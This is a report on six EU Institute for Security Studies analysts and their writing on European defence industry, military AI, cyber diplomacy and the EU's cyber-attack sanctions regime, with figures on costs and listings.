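# Six analysts and the EU Institute for Security Studies' work on technology and defence

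## The institute and the six researchers' careers

The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) is the EU's agency for research on foreign, security and defence policy. It is based in Paris, with a liaison office in Brussels, and has 40 staff, according to the EU's official profile. Its analysts write for the officials and politicians who make EU policy, but anyone can read what they publish.

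Six researchers are associated with the institute's work on technology and defence. Daniel Fiott wrote about Europe's defence industry, and Simona Soare wrote about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Patryk Pawlak ran the institute's work on cyber diplomacy, the negotiations between states over conduct in cyberspace. Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow of the think tank Carnegie Europe, covered new technologies for the same programme. Florence Gaub specialised in foresight, the structured study of possible futures, and Alice Ekman specialised in China and the rest of Asia.

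### Who runs and funds the institute

The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, founded the institute by a legal act in July 2001, and it opened the next year. *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014) sets out its present rules. Under them, the institute is to "contribute to the development of EU strategic thinking" through analysis, publications and events, and to connect EU institutions with outside experts.

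EU member states fund the institute directly, each in proportion to its gross national income. Each has one representative on the board, as does the European Commission. The High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, chairs the board and gives the institute operational direction. The Political and Security Committee, a standing body of member-state ambassadors, provides political supervision. The board approves the work programme every year. It decides most questions by qualified majority, but the budget requires unanimity, so any one government can block it.

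The same decision guarantees the director and the analysts "intellectual independence and operational autonomy". Formally, governments approve the subjects and the analysts reach their own conclusions. In practice, the two sides are still close. The current director, Steven Everts, took over from Gustav Lindstrom in September 2023 and came straight from the EU's diplomatic service, where he advised the High Representative on strategy and communications, according to the service's announcement, *EU Institute for Security Studies* (EEAS, 2023).

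The institute's best-known series is the Chaillot Paper, its long format. It also publishes Briefs, which are short policy papers usually of about eight pages, as well as commentaries, books and a series called Analysis. A typical Chaillot Paper is written for a particular reader. *Ten ideas for the new team* (Everts and Zorić, 2024), for example, gathered ten proposals for the Commission and High Representative about to take office that autumn, including one by Ekman on relations with China.

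### The terms of the debate

Much of the institute's defence writing concerns a few EU instruments. The Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP) is the framework under which the EU runs military and civilian missions abroad. The European Defence Fund (EDF), in operation since 2021, pays for joint defence research and development from the EU budget. Under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), which dates from 2017, participating member states accept binding commitments to one another and run joint defence projects, largely with national money.

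Two broader ideas recur in the arguments about these instruments. Strategic autonomy is the EU's ability to act in security and defence without depending on others, in practice usually the United States. Technological sovereignty, a narrower idea, is having enough control over key technologies that outside suppliers or governments cannot dictate their use.

Neither idea has to mean self-sufficiency. In *Autonomy through partnerships*, Bômont and von der Brelie (2026) trace the related term "digital sovereignty" to EU policy documents of 2019 and 2020, where it covered Europe's industrial base, research and control over data. They argue that the EU cannot secure these by domestic effort alone, because it needs foreign partners to diversify its supply chains and support its positions in international forums. They base this on a survey of 199 digital initiatives that the EU leads, funds or coordinates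 around the world. The survey shows that the EU is active in every region, but a count of initiatives cannot show how much any of them reduced its dependence. Bômont and von der Brelie themselves judge the effort fragmented.

### Posts, dates and departures

According to EUISS's *Analyst Team*, the institute has up to nine resident senior analysts, who must be nationals of an EU member state and who stay for three to five years. A departure is therefore routine and is not by itself evidence of a quarrel or a failed programme.

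EUISS's *Organisation chart* (2026) lists 13 analyst posts in the research team as of March. Seven have senior titles, one is the Research Director, and the other five are policy or research analysts.

| Researcher | Role at or with the institute | Dates | Post held now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Fiott | Senior Analyst for defence | 2016–2022 | Assistant Professor and programme head, Vrije Universiteit Brussel; Non-resident Senior Fellow, Elcano Royal Institute |
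| Simona Soare | Senior Associate Analyst for transatlantic defence and EU–NATO cooperation | Around 2020 | Senior Lecturer or Professor at Lancaster University (biographies differ); Senior Associate Fellow, RUSI |
| Florence Gaub | Senior Analyst, then Deputy Director | About 2013 to May 2022 | Director of the Research Division, NATO Defense College |
| Patryk Pawlak | Brussels Executive Officer and head of cyber and digital work | To the end of 2022 | Visiting Scholar, Carnegie Europe; Part-Time Professor, European University Institute |
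| Raluca Csernatoni | Team leader on new technologies for a shared project, employed by Carnegie Europe | Ongoing | Fellow, Carnegie Europe; professor, Vrije Universiteit Brussel |
| Alice Ekman | Senior Analyst for Asia, then Research Director | Since September 2019 | Research Director, EUISS |

The three-to-five-year rule has exceptions. Fiott stayed about six years, and Ekman had been there almost seven by July 2026. According to *Florence Gaub*, an EUISS staff biography, Gaub worked there for nine, first as an analyst and then as deputy director. But the usual stay is shorter than the EU's seven-year budgets, which set funding for programmes such as the EDF, so an analyst who argues for a programme may well leave before anyone can judge its results.

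Fiott moved to the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the university where he had taken his doctorate. He heads its Defence, Investment and Innovation programme, according to CSDS's *Daniel Fiott*. He is also a fellow at the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, where he works on defence and its industries, according to the institute's *Daniel Fiott*.

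Soare worked in EU politics before researching it full time. EU Cyber Direct's *Simona R. Soare* lists her as senior security and defence adviser to a vice-president of the European Parliament from 2015 to 2020. During that time she was also the Parliament's delegate in the negotiations over the EDF and the smaller programmes that preceded it. Her dates at the institute are less certain. She edited an EUISS volume on transatlantic relations in October 2020, and by November 2021 she was publishing with the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank where she became a research fellow.

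Her present rank is also uncertain. Lancaster University's *Dr Simona Soare*, a staff profile from 2025, lists her as Senior Lecturer. RUSI's *Dr Simona Soare*, her biography at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, lists her as Professor of Strategy and Technology. A promotion would explain the difference. According to the RUSI biography, she also co-chairs two panels of NATO's science organisation, one on AI and interoperability (the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together) and the other on the safety of military AI.

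Gaub left the institute's second-highest post for other official roles. NATO Defense College's *Florence Gaub* lists her work as a foresight adviser at the EU Council and as special adviser to Maroš Šefčovič, a European Commissioner. Her move to the college, NATO's school in Rome for senior officers and officials, took her back to the alliance where she had started in 2009.

Pawlak led the institute's Brussels office and, from 2018 to 2022, EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded cyber diplomacy project that the institute runs with Carnegie and Leiden University. He is now a visiting scholar at Carnegie, according to Carnegie Europe's *Patryk Pawlak*. Carnegie Europe also lists him as a visiting fellow at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, but the EUI, the better authority on its own staff, lists him as a part-time professor. The project he directed there, on the future of the internet,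 began in December 2023 and was planned to last two years, according to RUSI's *Dr Patryk Pawlak*, so it was due to finish around the end of 2025.

Csernatoni fits this pattern least. Her Carnegie Endowment biography, *Raluca Csernatoni*, lists no post at the institute, and she works on EU Cyber Direct as a Carnegie employee. She also teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, in the same centre as Fiott. Ekman joined the institute from the French Institute of International Relations in Paris, where she had headed China research. Her older EUISS biography, *Alice Ekman*, still gives her first title at the institute, Senior Analyst for Asia.

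### How an argument reaches policy

A signed paper is the most visible way for an analyst to reach policymakers, but nobody has to read it. A commissioned study is at least one that someone has asked for. The European Parliament published reports by Gaub on Hezbollah in 2013 and on counterterrorism cooperation with the EU's southern neighbours in 2017. Fiott has also written for the Parliament, including a co-written study on how the EU might select defence projects of common interest.

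The institute's analysts meet officials at conferences it holds with governments, including a series on AI and defence in 2019. Ekman has also managed its regular "Track 1.5" dialogues with Asian partners, which bring together officials and outside experts. These talks fall between formal diplomacy (Track 1) and unofficial exchange (Track 2), and participants can test positions that a government would not yet officially endorse.

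EU-funded projects involve the institute most directly in the work of government. The 2014 decision allows it to take extra money from member states or EU institutions for particular projects, which have become a large part of its work. The March 2026 chart lists nine posts in two projects, EU Cyber Direct and a programme on global threats called SCOPE, compared with the 13 for analysts. Under Pawlak, EU Cyber Direct helped to organise the EU's consultations on cyber policy with partner countries. Such work gives analysts real access, but it also makes them contractors who carry out a policy the EU has already chosen, and outsiders will struggle to distinguish their role as analysts from their role as contractors.

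It is hard to prove how far any of this work changed a decision. The institute's papers carry a notice that the views in them are "solely those of the author(s)" and do not necessarily reflect those of the EU. The notice protects the analyst's freedom, and it also means that publication by an EU agency is not evidence of the EU's agreement. Official strategies result from bargaining among 27 governments and seldom credit the think-tank papers their drafters read.

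Most claims of influence therefore come from the researchers' own biographies. In Fiott's, CSDS credits him with "a central role in shaping policy debates on European defence", which is too general to test. It also makes two more specific claims, that he contributed to the EU Global Strategy, the foreign policy programme of 2016, and that he assisted in drafting the Strategic Compass, the defence plan that member states adopted in 2022. The second claim is more substantial. Fiott joined the institute in 2016 and the Global Strategy appeared that June, so he could have worked on it there for a few months at most. By the time of the Compass, he had been the institute's defence analyst for years. Even so, "assisting" could mean anything from commenting on a draft to writing parts of it.

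Press coverage is easier to document but proves less. The EUISS reports that *Foreign Policy* and the *Financial Times* both cited a Brief on rebuilding Europe's defences by Luigi Scazzieri, one of its current analysts. The citations are good evidence that journalists read the Brief and found it useful, but they don't show whether any defence ministry did.

The institute's design also makes its influence on policy hard to establish. Member states approve its work programme, so its analysts tend to write about questions that governments have already taken up. When a policy later resembles a paper, the paper may have prompted it, or both may have grown out of the same discussions. The evidence is more convincing when an analyst's name is on an official document. Pawlak and Nayia Barmpaliou, for example, wrote the European Commission's guidance on helping other countries build up their cyber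 defences.

### The analysts of 2026

Other people now cover most of the subjects that the six once did. Clotilde Bômont, co-author of the survey of digital initiatives, holds the cyber and digital technologies portfolio. According to EU Cyber Direct's page *Clotilde Bômont*, she came from IRSEM, the research institute of the French armed forces ministry, and also supports EU Cyber Direct, the project Pawlak used to lead. In her latest Brief, published in September 2026 and listed in EUISS's *Cyber*, she and the institute's Africa analyst, Rossella Marangio, argue for closer digital cooperation between the EU and Africa.

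Ekman's former Asia portfolio covered China, the Korean Peninsula, Japan, India and South-East Asia. Tim Rühlig and Lizza Bomassi now share that region, with Rühlig covering China and its global role and Bomassi the Indo-Pacific.

Joris Teer, who is responsible for economic security and technology, joined the EUISS in April 2024 from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank. According to the EUISS, he also advises an 18-month project on Europe's foreign policy for semiconductors, run by four think tanks and co-funded by the EU. In his Chaillot Paper on China's export controls, he treats critical raw materials as a threat in every negotiation between the EU and Beijing. The EUISS's summary of his view is that Europe is "nowhere close" to ending its dependence on China for these materials within the next decade.

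Scazzieri holds the CSDP portfolio and leads the institute's analysis of the defence industry, previously Fiott's subject. He joined after about eight years at the Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank where he served as assistant director in 2025, according to CER's *Luigi Scazzieri*. The Brief that the newspapers covered argues that Europeans can overcome many of the obstacles to rearming together if they work in pairs and small groups of countries whose military needs are already close.

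## Daniel Fiott and Simona Soare on defence industry and military AI

Fiott and Soare both thought that Europe was spending too little on digital technology. Fiott feared that Europeans would lose control over their own equipment and data, while Soare feared that they would no longer be able to fight alongside American forces.

### AI as an enabler

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Fiott and Gustav Lindstrom, then the institute's director, asked what AI could do for EU missions abroad. Their main claim was that AI is a "strategic enabler", meaning that it improves something else, such as cyber defence, a supply chain or an unmanned vehicle, and cannot be fielded by itself like a tank. On this view, a government gains very little from buying an algorithm without the data, sensors and trained staff to go with it. They thought AI differed from other enablers, such as fuel or electricity,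 in that it changes how people make decisions in a conflict.

They sorted the possible uses of AI in CSDP missions into detection, preparation and protection. For detection, the EU Satellite Centre already had software that found ships in satellite images and measured their length, and the EU's counter-piracy operation, Atalanta, might use similar tools to pick out vessels behaving oddly. For preparation, planners might use software to rank the options for a mission by cost, staffing or likely casualties. For protection, a force sent to separate two armies might use autonomous or nearly autonomous vehicles to rescue and evacuate people.

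Of these applications, only ship detection existed, and the rest were suggestions. Software that estimates casualties needs past data, which Fiott and Lindstrom admitted may be scarce. They also asked who would be accountable if a system acted outside the limits people had set for it. They expected AI to work alongside human operators for a long time.

They measured Europe's standing in AI research by counting journal articles. A search for "Artificial Intelligence" in Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned about 62,000 peer-reviewed articles since 2008. Research centres in the EU's 28 member states had published 19,051 of them (30.7%), compared with 15.6% for China and 15.4% for the United States. The EU total included the United Kingdom, which had already voted to leave. Without the UK's 3,547 articles, the EU had 15,504 (25.0%), still well ahead of China and the United States.

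American companies nevertheless went on to build the leading AI systems, with Chinese developers as their closest competitors. An article count was a poor guide to this because it gives a minor article the same weight as a breakthrough and leaves out conference papers, in which computer scientists publish much of their best work. It also doesn't measure the money, computing power and engineers inside private companies. Fiott and Lindstrom did write that companies such as Google and Microsoft were making most of the advances, and they warned that article numbers were an unreliable measure of investment. Their patent figures were a better warning, since the European register listed only a little over 200 AI-related patents and non-EU manufacturers had filed many of them.

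BCG's *The Future of Defense Technology* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from far more data, about 250 million publications and 90 million patent records. It found that Europe has strong researchers but struggles to turn their work into defence products. It puts much of the blame on Europe's armed forces, which have not been steady customers. Fiott and Lindstrom had focused mainly on investment, skills and links with civilian firms.

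The institute held one of its 2019 conferences on AI and defence in November with Finland, which then chaired the Council of the EU. Officials there discussed whether the EU and NATO could cooperate on AI, according to EUISS's *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence*. Finland had already circulated a paper on digitalisation and AI in defence that May with Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands, so governments were setting the agenda on this subject at least as much as the institute was.

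### Fiott on markets, money and data

Fiott's other 2019 writing was about who could take part in Europe's defence programmes. His June Brief, *The Poison Pill*, dealt with American complaints that the rules for the EDF and PESCO would shut out US companies. The EDF generally excludes firms controlled by a non-EU country unless they provide security guarantees. Washington saw this as protectionism, but the United States also has strict rules. When a European weapon contains a controlled American component, its maker needs US permission to export it, so a European government that pays to develop a weapon has a practical reason to care where the parts come from.

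That December, Fiott's Chaillot Paper 156, *Strategic Investment*, addressed the geopolitical purpose of the EU's spending on its defence industry. The purpose matters because a fund meant to support companies will finance different projects from one meant to reduce dependence on other countries.

Fiott (2020) applied the same concern to software and data in *Digitalising Defence*, which was much less enthusiastic about technology than the Brief on AI. He distinguished digitisation, the conversion of analogue information into computer code, from digitalisation, the wider change that follows when armed forces connect their computers, sensors and data. Digitalisation has military benefits, but every new connection gives an enemy another way in. In 2009 a computer worm called Conficker infected French naval systems and grounded Rafale fighter jets. Fiott wanted armed forces to draw up scenarios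 in which they had to operate with only analogue equipment.

He also doubted that technology would solve problems of organisation. Branches of the same armed forces guard their data from one another because holding it gives them influence. Armed forces of different countries share even less. Those that store their data with a few large companies may also come to depend on them. American firms held about 70% of the world cloud market in 2019. Fiott warned that, in the most extreme case, this concentration could reduce a military's access to its own information.

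His proposals were modest by comparison. Nobody had a reliable picture of how digital Europe's armed forces were, so he suggested that governments report on it through two procedures they already followed: the Coordinated Annual Review on Defence, a survey of national defence plans, and the yearly plans that PESCO members submit. He saw no need for a new PESCO project or binding commitment. He thought the EU could eventually create a "common defence data space", modelled on the shared data pools that the Commission was planning for sectors such as health and energy. This might make equipment cheaper to buy and run.

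Fiott expected critics to call this approach timid, and that criticism would have been partly fair. Reporting can show a defence minister that the country is behind, but it cannot make the minister spend money or share data. The approach's advantage was that governments had already agreed to the procedures and did not have to negotiate new ones.

Fiott called the EU's long-term budget for 2021–2027 a test of how serious governments were about the digital agenda. They did badly on defence, agreeing to about €8 billion for the EDF when the Commission had asked for €13 billion. The Commission had also wanted €6.5 billion for military mobility, which means adapting roads, bridges and regulations so that troops can cross Europe quickly. It got about €1.7 billion. Governments added €1.5 billion to the EDF in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed the politics of defence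 spending, but the fund was still smaller than the Commission's original request.

The money is also spread thinly. The Commission announced in April 2025 that 62 projects would share €910 million, an average of less than €15 million each. These sums pay for research and prototypes, but national governments still have to buy the finished equipment. It is too early to say how many projects will lead to weapons in service. The small research programme that preceded the fund is not an encouraging precedent. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2023 that it had produced limited results and left little time to learn from them.

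In 2021 Fiott edited Chaillot Paper 169, *European Sovereignty: Strategy and interdependence*. The subtitle fits his general position, as he did not expect Europe to make everything itself. In the Brief on digitalisation he objected to being "wholly dependent" on foreign technology, which leaves plenty of room for buying some of it. He did not say how much dependence would be too much.

### Soare on the transatlantic gap

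In March 2020, the EUISS published both Fiott's digital Brief and *Digital Divide?*, in which Soare examined what American plans for military AI would mean for Europe. The US Department of Defense had released an AI strategy in 2019 to preserve its military superiority over China and Russia. The department wanted to connect its sensors, computers and commanders in a single network. AI would sort the data and suggest courses of action for people to choose from. US forces could then threaten an enemy in several ways at once, each requiring its own response.

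Soare saw a large gap between this plan and what the Pentagon was doing. The Pentagon had mostly applied AI to low-risk work such as logistics and maintenance, where savings were easiest to get. She described three obstacles to going further.

The Pentagon depended on private companies for the technology, but the two sides distrusted each other and worked to different timetables. A long dispute over a $10 billion cloud contract had delayed the shared store of algorithms and data that the Pentagon planned to run on that cloud.

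It also had to buy software much faster. Its acquisitions took 7.5 years on average, but it wanted new software within three months to two years. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video for counterterrorism operations in the Middle East, had gone from prototype to first upgrade in under three years. Soare cautioned against reading too much into such cases. It is easier to add AI to an F-35 than to an F-16, which predates the digital era, and harder still to spread a system from the unit that tested it to the rest of the force. She quoted a study in which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, warned that some investments might take 5 to 15 years to produce anything usable.

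The remaining obstacle was money, because the Pentagon had to pay to modernise its forces while keeping them ready to fight. Soare thought it had not yet found the right balance.

Europeans had many of the same problems as the Americans, with smaller budgets and less urgency, so Soare did not conclude that Europe had time to catch up. American programmes for AI-enabled capabilities ran for under two years, while the few PESCO projects in the area had no delivery deadline. Europe's one advantage, in her view, was that it had less old software to replace and so might be able to skip a stage.

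Faster American adoption of AI could weaken interoperability because allied forces use a mix of old and new systems, which produce data in different forms. If the United States and a few wealthy allies introduce advanced AI, the others can buy simpler systems that roughly keep up or specialise in one niche. Either way, they come to depend on the leaders, including for the information NATO uses to make decisions. Allies who see different information will take longer to agree, and the United States will be more tempted to act alone.

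This mechanism is plausible, but Soare had little direct evidence for it. She compared AI with cyber capabilities, where she thought the alliance had already split in this way. She also mentioned the recent American withdrawal from Syria and killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, which show that Washington was willing to act alone, but not that a gap in AI was a reason.

She also noticed a less obvious risk, that a large American force in Europe becomes harder to justify if AI makes small units more effective and easier to defend. Those troops are valuable partly because an attack on Poland or Estonia would also be an attack on Americans, and an automated warehouse full of American equipment would not reassure allies in the same way.

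According to Soare's EUISS Brief, seven of the 27 EU countries accounted for 90% of European research and development on defence AI. This supports her view that Europe had a digital divide of its own, though she gave no source beside the number. Europe's larger states dominate most kinds of defence research, so the concentration may have had little to do with AI in particular.

The other figure is that 34% of NATO members, about ten of the 29 at the time, used Chinese AI surveillance technology. It is based on 2019 data from the Carnegie Endowment. The technology includes facial recognition and city cameras, which are mostly for police and local authorities. The figure is good evidence that allies disagreed about the risks of buying from China, but it does not measure how many of their armed forces used Chinese software.

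### What digitalisation would cost

The two Briefs of March 2020 give different cost estimates. Fiott put the cost of modernising and digitalising Europe's armed forces at $120–140 billion, or $20–30 billion a year. Soare put the cost of closing the digital gap at $30–50 billion a year for a decade, or $300–500 billion in total. Both cited the same 2017 report, *More European, More Connected and More Capable*. The Munich Security Conference says in its *European Defense Report* that it produced the 2017 report with the consultancy McKinsey and the Hertie School, a university in Berlin.

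Fiott's total is better supported. Bachmann, Bunde and colleagues' article *Now or Never*, which is based on the report by staff of the conference and McKinsey, gives the same $120–140 billion as the investment gap in "interconnectedness and digitization". Fiott's annual figure also fits this total if the work takes five to seven years, since that comes to $17–28 billion a year.

Soare's annual figure has some support too. According to Politico's account of the report, republished by the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, Europe needed to invest between €27.2 billion and €40.8 billion a year. At the exchange rate of late 2017, that was about $32–48 billion, very close to her range. But the period was five to seven years, not ten. Over that shorter period, her annual figure gives a total of $150–350 billion. Hertie School's *Modernising Europe's security and defence* also mentions up to €41 billion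 a year, but it was repeating Politico, so it is not a separate confirmation.

The two annual figures probably measure different things. In the Politico account, most of the money would go on connecting weapons systems and some on joint data centres and cyber experts. Fiott's figure may cover only the connections and Soare's the whole package. Neither account supports her "decade", though.

The difference affects Soare's argument. She wrote that the annual cost exceeded everything EU members spent on defence research and development, and that they would find it very hard to sustain. At Fiott's total, the cost looks high but affordable. Bachmann and colleagues calculated that European countries would have an extra $114 billion a year if they all spent 2% of GDP on defence. Many of them now aim to spend 5% by 2035, including 3.5% on core defence. On either estimate, money is less of an obstacle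 than it was in 2020. The EDF, at between €1 billion and €1.5 billion a year, could never have covered more than a small part of the cost, so national budgets would always have had to cover most of it.

### Dependence in 2025 and 2026

Project Maven, Soare's example of quick American adoption, has since spread to NATO. In March 2025 the alliance bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO's military headquarters announced the purchase in April and called it one of the fastest in the alliance's history, saying it took six months from setting out the requirement to acquiring the system.

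Soare had written that Europeans would be under pressure to keep up with the United States by imitating it or by buying off the shelf, and NATO did the latter. The purchase eases one of her worries, because officers from small countries at a NATO headquarters can now use the same software as their American colleagues, but it doesn't improve the older systems in their national forces. It also adds to the dependence that worried Fiott, since the alliance now relies on an American company for a tool its commanders use to run operations.

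National armed forces are in a similar position. Sawers (2026), in *Europe's armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds*, describes a think tank's finding that most European militaries depend on large American technology companies, which exposes critical systems to a possible "kill switch". Fiott raised the same danger six years earlier as an extreme case. The finding shows how widespread the exposure is, but not whether an American government would ever use it.

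European analysts have become less confident of American support. Soare had called cooperation with Washington on digital defence a "strategic necessity". Chaillot Paper 190 from the EUISS (2026) starts from the view that Europeans can no longer take American support for granted and must be able to defend themselves against Russia with much less of it. It recommends a European model of deterrence that does not copy everything the United States does. If Europe follows that advice, it will have less need to keep up with every American system and more reason to control its own, which is closer to Fiott's priorities than to Soare's.

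Cooperation on AI has not become easier since then. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara (2026) lists European positions on China and the unpredictability of US policy among the main barriers, both of which Soare had identified in 2020. Calcara sees better prospects where the two sides' interests are closer, such as older types of computer chip.

Soare's later work moved from the gap between allies to how armed forces buy and use software. *Software-Defined Defence* (2023), which she wrote with Pavneet Singh and Meia Nouwens, examines a model in which armed forces separate software from hardware, so that they can improve a weapon by updating its code instead of waiting for a new platform. The model is a response to the F-16 problem in her earlier Brief.

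She was not optimistic that Europe would change quickly enough. In IISS's *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU* (2023), she judged that neither organisation was likely to reach its digital milestones by 2030 without major change in the short term. She blamed persistent under-investment, slow reform of procurement and budgeting, and disputes over who controls data and who may use it. Larger defence budgets can fix only the under-investment. Case studies in RUSI's *European Digital Defence Priorities in an Uncertain World* identify another problem, a shortage of digital skills in every country examined, which higher private-sector salaries make worse. All the countries said that interoperability with NATO was important, but they interpreted NATO's standards differently.

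## Patryk Pawlak and Raluca Csernatoni on cyber diplomacy and new technologies

Fiott and Soare wrote mainly about what Europe's armed forces should buy and from whom. Pawlak studied how states treat one another's computer networks and what the EU can do to those who attack its members. Csernatoni studied the EU's ambitions in military technology and was warier of them than Fiott or Soare were.

### EU Cyber Direct

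EU Cyber Direct began in 2018 to support the EU's cyber diplomacy through research, meetings and training. The EUISS initially ran it with the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology policy. The Partnership Instrument, an EU budget line for cooperation with other countries, funded the project, according to Cybil Portal's *EU Cyber Direct*.

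The project's initial partner countries were Brazil, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. It also covered Latin America and Asia-Pacific as regions, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *EU Cyber Direct*. The EU mostly had to coordinate positions with the United States or Japan, but it had to argue with China about what the rules should be.

Carnegie Europe and Leiden University replaced the two original partners in 2021. The new consortium had €3.5 million for three years, of which Leiden received almost €1 million, according to Leiden University's *ISGA gains major European cyber project* (2021). The EUISS coordinated the project, and Leiden supplied academic research, conferences and workshops on how international law applies online. Csernatoni, at Carnegie Europe, led the work on new technologies. Dennis Broeders, who ran Leiden's share, wanted to reach the many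 governments in Africa, Asia and South America that had not yet formed a view on how states should govern the internet.

Leiden's part ended in 2024. The EUISS and Carnegie Europe now run the project with funding from the European Commission's Service for Foreign Policy Instruments, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Supporting the EU's cyber diplomacy*. Besides holding the consultations with partner countries, the project has published edited volumes on international law and short briefs such as *Cyber accountability building* (2024) by Andrea Calderaro, who now directs the project.

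Pawlak saw the limits of such projects while running this one. In *Guardian of the Galaxy*, Pawlak and Biersteker (2019) told the EU that "cyber diplomacy cannot be outsourced" to the organisations that carry out EU-funded work. They argued that paying for projects abroad is no substitute for political engagement by the EU's own diplomats.

### How the EU sanctions a hacker

*Guardian of the Galaxy*, Chaillot Paper 155, is about the sanctions regime for cyber-attacks that the EU adopted in May 2019. Pawlak edited it with Thomas Biersteker, a sanctions scholar at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. The regime's penalties are conventional. The EU can freeze the assets of a person or organisation, forbid anyone in the EU to give them money, and ban individuals from entering.

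The regime covers attacks with a link outside the EU and a "significant effect", as well as attempts that could have had one. Governments consider the number of people and countries affected, the money lost and the kind of data stolen, but the rules set no threshold. Pawlak and Biersteker expected arguments about which attacks were significant, because the same attack does more damage in a country that has neglected its defences, and other governments may not want to quarrel with Russia or China over a neighbour's carelessness.

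Before any of this, someone has to work out who carried out the attack. Investigators compare the malicious code and servers with those from earlier attacks, and analysts ask who had a motive. In 2019 only the United Kingdom (which has since left the EU), the Netherlands, France and Estonia had publicly acknowledged that they could do this well. The other member states relied on private security companies or on what allies told them. Even specialists get it wrong, and different researchers blamed the malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics on North Korea, Russia and China.

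A member state or the High Representative then proposes a listing and presents evidence to the other governments. Diplomats discuss the politics in one working group, and sanctions specialists settle the legal and financial details in another. After the member states' ambassadors agree, the Council must approve the listing unanimously, so any government can stop it. The Council publishes its reasons and must review the list at least once a year. National authorities enforce the measures.

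A listed person can challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice, which examines the facts as well as the procedure. Governments prefer evidence from open sources because they would have to ask the court to keep secret intelligence confidential. Pawlak and Biersteker thought that outsiders often misunderstood this combination of a political decision and judicial review. The combination protects people from wrongful listing, which matters when attackers plant false clues, but it also slows the EU down.

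The EU took more than five years to impose sanctions over the attack on the German parliament, the Bundestag. Hackers broke into the parliament's network in the spring of 2015 and disrupted it for several days. In May 2020 German prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant for Dmitry Badin, an officer of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and Berlin pressed for EU sanctions. That October the Council imposed sanctions on Badin, GRU head Igor Kostyukov and the GRU unit it held responsible.

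The EU did not formally blame Russia. Its 2019 rules separate sanctioning a person from attributing an attack to a state, which each government decides for itself. Pawlak and Biersteker doubted that this distinction would hold in practice, and it seems hard to maintain once the head of a country's military intelligence is on the sanctions list.

The Council has added names on seven occasions, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and its later announcement.

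| Date | People | Entities | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6 | 3 | WannaCry, NotPetya and other attacks |
| October 2020 | 2 | 1 | The 2015 attack on the Bundestag |
| June 2024 | 6 | 0 | Attacks on critical infrastructure and state functions |
| January 2025 | 3 | 0 | GRU attacks on Estonia in 2020 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 3 | Attacks by Chinese and Iranian companies |
| July 2026 | 8 | 4 | Russian malware, ransomware and phishing |
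| November 2026 | 0 | 1 | The pro-Russian hacker group NoName057(16) |
| **Total** | **27** | **12** | |

EconoTimes' *EU Sanctions Moscow Political Technology Firm and Pro-Russian Hacker Group* (2026) gives the same total of 27 people and 12 entities. The additions to the list add up to this total, so nobody appears to have been permanently removed. The Council announced sanctions on nine Russians in July, but only eight joined the cyber list, according to SMB's *Cyber-Attacks Regime* (2026), a notice from Malta's sanctions board. The larger figures of 111 people and 21 entities in The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026) belong to a separate regime for Russian efforts to destabilise Europe.

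### Whether the sanctions change behaviour

Pawlak and Biersteker made modest claims for sanctions. They drew on the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research project that found that United Nations sanctions achieved their stated aims 22% of the time. The sanctions forced a change of behaviour in only 10% of cases. They were more effective at constraining a target, for example by cutting off its money (28%), and at signalling which conduct is unacceptable (27%).

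These rates are a starting point for assessing cyber sanctions but cannot predict their results. UN sanctions mostly deal with wars, terrorism and nuclear programmes, and often include arms embargoes or trade bans, which the EU's cyber regime lacks. Research on the UN cases suggests that listing individuals without wider measures rarely works and has the poorest record of the options. The EU deliberately chose this approach because wider measures would have meant accusing a state.

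The most serious objection to the sanctions regime is that a Russian officer who never planned to holiday in France or open an account in Frankfurt loses almost nothing when the EU lists him, and his government loses even less. Pawlak and Biersteker acknowledged that the EU wanted to change how states behave without saying which states it meant. They added that some hackers might treat a listing as "a badge of honour".

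They answered that critics apply too narrow a test. Sanctions can also make an attack more expensive to carry out, or signal to undecided governments that a kind of conduct is unacceptable. For either purpose, they argued, the EU had to combine sanctions with criminal investigations, diplomacy and help for countries under attack. They also wanted member states to agree minimum standards of evidence for joint attribution, to make the signal clearer. They suggested that a criminal case might serve the EU better where it was likely to act too slowly to affect the target.

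The answer is sound but limited, and it relies heavily on signalling. Pawlak and Biersteker wrote that UN sanctions were most effective as signals, but in their own figures signalling scores a point below constraint, and both fail in nearly three-quarters of cases. The EU also weakens its signal when it lists a state's officers but declines to name the state.

Events since 2019 give little sign of deterrence, and no state is known to have changed course because of the EU's sanctions. The EU listed GRU officers in 2020 and was listing Russians again in 2025 and 2026. NoName057(16) appeared in March 2022, some 20 months after the first listings, and later claimed attacks on government, energy, transport and water-supply websites. This does not prove that the sanctions had no effect, since nobody can count the attacks that hackers decided against, and Russia's war against Ukraine gave them a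 motive too strong for any asset freeze to offset.

The older listings are probably becoming less likely to work. In the UN cases, about 40% of the successes in changing behaviour came within the first year, while about 60% of the failures involved sanctions that had lasted more than three years. Stubborn targets face longer sanctions, so duration may be a result of failure rather than its cause. The EU has kept Huaying Haitai, a Chinese company, on its list since 2020. In May 2026 it renewed the listings for another year and updated its reasons for listing the company, according to Politis' *EU Targets Hackers Linked to Major Global Cyber Operations* (2026).

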